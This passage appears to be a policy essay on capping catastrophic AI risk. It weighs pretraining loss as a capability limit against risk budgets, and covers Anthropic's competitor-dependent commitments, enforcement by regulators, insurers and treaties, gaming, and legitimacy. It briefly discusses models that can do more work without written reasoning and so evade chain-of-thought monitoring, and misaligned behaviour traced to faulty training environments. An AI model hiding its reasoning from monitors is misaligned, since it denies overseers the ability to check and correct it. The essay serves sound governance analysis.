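Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed it, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

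Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The measure is also easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks a developer could very easily change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed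 Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays the concern that developers could use the time before a limit loosens to find better ways to train.

These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure, which Pachocki did not propose. One reason to keep it is that it may track a danger the first limit is meant to control, even where it misses other gains in ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Changes in a model's design can also increase this danger, so it would be safer to test directly how much each model can do without written reasoning.

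Kaplan suggests tracking that kind of danger alongside loss by measuring a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal that companies should wait some time after training a new model before using internal models that advance the frontier to develop stronger ones.

### Why a capability limit is not a risk cap

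Even with better measures, a capability limit would not cap total risk. Suppose each model just below the limit poses a risk of 0.002 percent a year. Fifty such models pose a total risk of about 0.1 percent. If ten more developers each release ten such models, the total triples to about 0.3 percent, although no model has crossed the limit. The total can also rise without any change to the models, for example if a company connects them to more sensitive systems or accidentally switches off a filter.

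A capability limit also does not specify how much risk the people setting it accept. Altman and Brockman's limits would loosen as safeguards improved, but someone would have to judge each time whether the safeguards were adequate, so the accepted risk could gradually rise, as it can under a moving baseline.

A capability limit could still be more useful than a risk budget at first, because developers can apply it without knowing any probabilities. It also addresses the danger that each model will help build a more dangerous successor, which a risk budget could easily leave out. A sensible scheme would use both. It would limit how capable any one model can be and, for models under that limit, cap their number, their exposure or the flaws that are overdue for a fix.

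### Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has already made some of its restraint depend on what other developers do. An appendix to its current policy sets out commitments for three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument, unless it comes to believe it has lost its significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost,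 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

These commitments don't require a delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and not every competitor would be safe. This may be when total risk is highest and a cap would matter most. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

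The conditions may also be hard to establish. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation applies. If competitors redacted as much as Anthropic did from METR's November assessment, Anthropic could rarely get strong evidence about all of them. An evaluator with access to several companies could help by certifying that each company's argument was adequate without revealing the details.

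The idea behind the promises is still useful, because a company that won't stop alone may agree to stop if others do. A cap could work the same way, taking effect once all the leading developers had signed. But if it required every developer to sign, a single refusal could block it.

### Who could set and enforce a cap

The developers could agree on a cap sooner than anyone else could set one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss figures, and OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. But such an agreement would be voluntary, so any member could leave when it became expensive. Rivals that agree to hold back products may also be breaking competition law, even if their reason is safety.

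Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check whether they comply with an agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators from several organisations would monitor these figures and report incidents. To check a cap, they would only have to publish whether a company was within its limit, which reveals much less than the underlying evidence. However, they could not force a company that exceeded its limit to stop.

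A regulator could cap the total accepted risk if the law required its permission for each release. It could set the cap without the companies' agreement, charge each developer for the risk it added, and fine those that exceeded their share. This would require new legislation in both Europe and the United States. The regulator would also need enough expert staff to decide within weeks, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's slower methods are better suited to nuclear plants that run for decades than to AI models that last months.

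Insurers already work with something like a risk budget, because their capital limits how much they can promise to pay in one bad year. If developers had to buy insurance, those with weak safeguards would pay more, and an insurer that had reached its limit would refuse new business. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how they manage risk as well as by whether they meet the minimum rules. US courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost.

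Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps US nuclear liability at the insurance available to the industry, now roughly $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that this cap limits compensation but not the harm itself. A similar cap for AI would also make premiums reflect the risk less accurately. Suppose a release has a 0.002 percent yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but an insurer liable for at most $16 billion would expect to pay only $320,000 a year and would set its premium accordingly.

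Only states could extend a cap to developers in countries that would otherwise stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that this is possible. It limited the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and gave countries a reason to join by barring members from trading those chemicals with non-members. But chemical factories and shipments are easier to observe than training runs, and governments that want advanced AI for their armed forces may exempt themselves.

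A regulator is the strongest candidate to run a cap within one country. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and insurers would charge for the risk that remains under the cap. A treaty could later connect the national schemes. Anthropic suggests that independent bodies could enforce standards through voluntary arrangements until governments take over.

### False precision and gaming

One objection to a share as small as 0.002 percent is that nobody can distinguish it from 0.02 percent. The NRC's methods partly answer this objection, because a regulator can use uncertain numbers if it treats them as approximate, examines cases near the limit more closely and also requires protections that do not depend on the estimate. The regulator could also count the top of each developer's estimated range against the cap, which would reward better evidence. A developer that narrowed its range from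 0.001–0.05 percent to 0.001–0.01 percent would free 0.04 percentage points under the cap, even though its model had not changed.

But counting the top of Anthropic's range for novel weapons against the budget would exhaust it at once. Supporters of a cap can reply that the same uncertainty exists without one, and that companies now resolve it in their own favour. That is a good reason to demand better evidence, but regulators could not enforce a limit of 0.002 percent today. A cap on overdue flaws or exposure is more defensible for now because an inspector could show that a developer had broken it.

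Developers would try to game any of these measures, as Kaplan expects them to do with loss. They could divide one release into several small updates, move a model from public to internal use, or give the regulator a low estimate. A regulator could count accumulated changes, as the NRC does, include internal use, and inspect without warning. It could also borrow the rule for sulphur dioxide, under which excess emissions reduce the next year's allowance. When Anthropic found that its biology filters had been off for eleven months, it corrected a rating. Under a budget with this rule, it would also have had a smaller risk allowance for its next releases. As with the register, the penalty would have to be much larger for mistakes that developers had concealed.

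### Lost benefits, newcomers and outsiders

A fixed cap can stop a release that would have done more good than harm. Suppose a model would save 1,200 lives a year through better medical care but add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people. The added risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so blocking the release would lead to 200 more deaths a year on average. OpenAI gives the search for treatments as one reason to keep building more capable AI.

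This is a real loss, but the calculation treats both numbers as equally reliable, and the risk could easily be several times larger. A cap would also usually delay a release rather than block it permanently. If the developer needs three months to improve the safeguards or retire an older model, patients lose only three months of the benefit. The regulator could reserve part of the budget for exceptional cases and publish its reasons whenever it used the reserve. Most products would need no share of the budget. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI argued for minimal extra burdens on most developers and deployments, which is compatible with a cap limited to the most capable models.

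A cap could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If five developers received the whole 0.1 percent free, a sixth would have to buy its share from a competitor, which could refuse to sell. If a regulator instead divided the total equally each year, each of the six would get about 0.017 percent. The regulator could also auction shares that expire after a year. An auction would favor the richest companies, so the regulator might need to reserve some shares for newcomers. Any of these rules would be fairer than a permanent right based on past releases.

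Risk from developers outside the scheme is harder to cap. If members kept their combined risk to 0.1 percent while an outsider added 0.3 percent, the total would be 0.4 percent. Subtracting the outsider's risk from the members' budget would require members to stop altogether, and their users might then move to the outsider. The members' budget should therefore be separate, with an estimate of the outside risk published beside it. Governments could deny outsiders access to their markets or to advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. These restrictions would not remove models that people have already downloaded, so members could honestly promise to limit only the risk they add themselves.

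### Whether a budget can be legitimate

Some critics would object to a risk budget even if the numbers were perfect, because they think nobody may accept a risk of human extinction for everyone else without the public's consent. A budget of 0.1 percent a year for extinction would mean about 8 million expected deaths a year and an almost 5 percent chance of extinction within 50 years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues more moderately that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, and that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds.

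In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI accepted in principle that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but said it did not yet know how to design a way to do this. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal likewise leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without naming a procedure.

Defenders of a budget can answer that developers already run some risk of catastrophe without asking anyone. Setting a maximum doesn't create that risk, and it gives the public a figure to reject. Refusing to set one doesn't eliminate the risk either. Eliminating it would require halting development and withdrawing any model that might contribute to a disaster. Some people favour doing that, and a legislature that set the budget at zero would be making the same kind of decision as one that set it at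 0.1 percent.

The objection is persuasive against a budget that companies agree among themselves, because they would be permitting one another to endanger people who had no vote. It is weaker against a limit set by law after public debate, although citizens of other countries and future generations would still have no say. Extinction would also need its own limit, far below the one for smaller disasters. Britain's upper limit for a nuclear accident that could kill 100 or more people is a hundred times stricter than 0.1 percent a year. A legislature could make any limit expire after a year or two, so that keeping or raising it would require another public vote.
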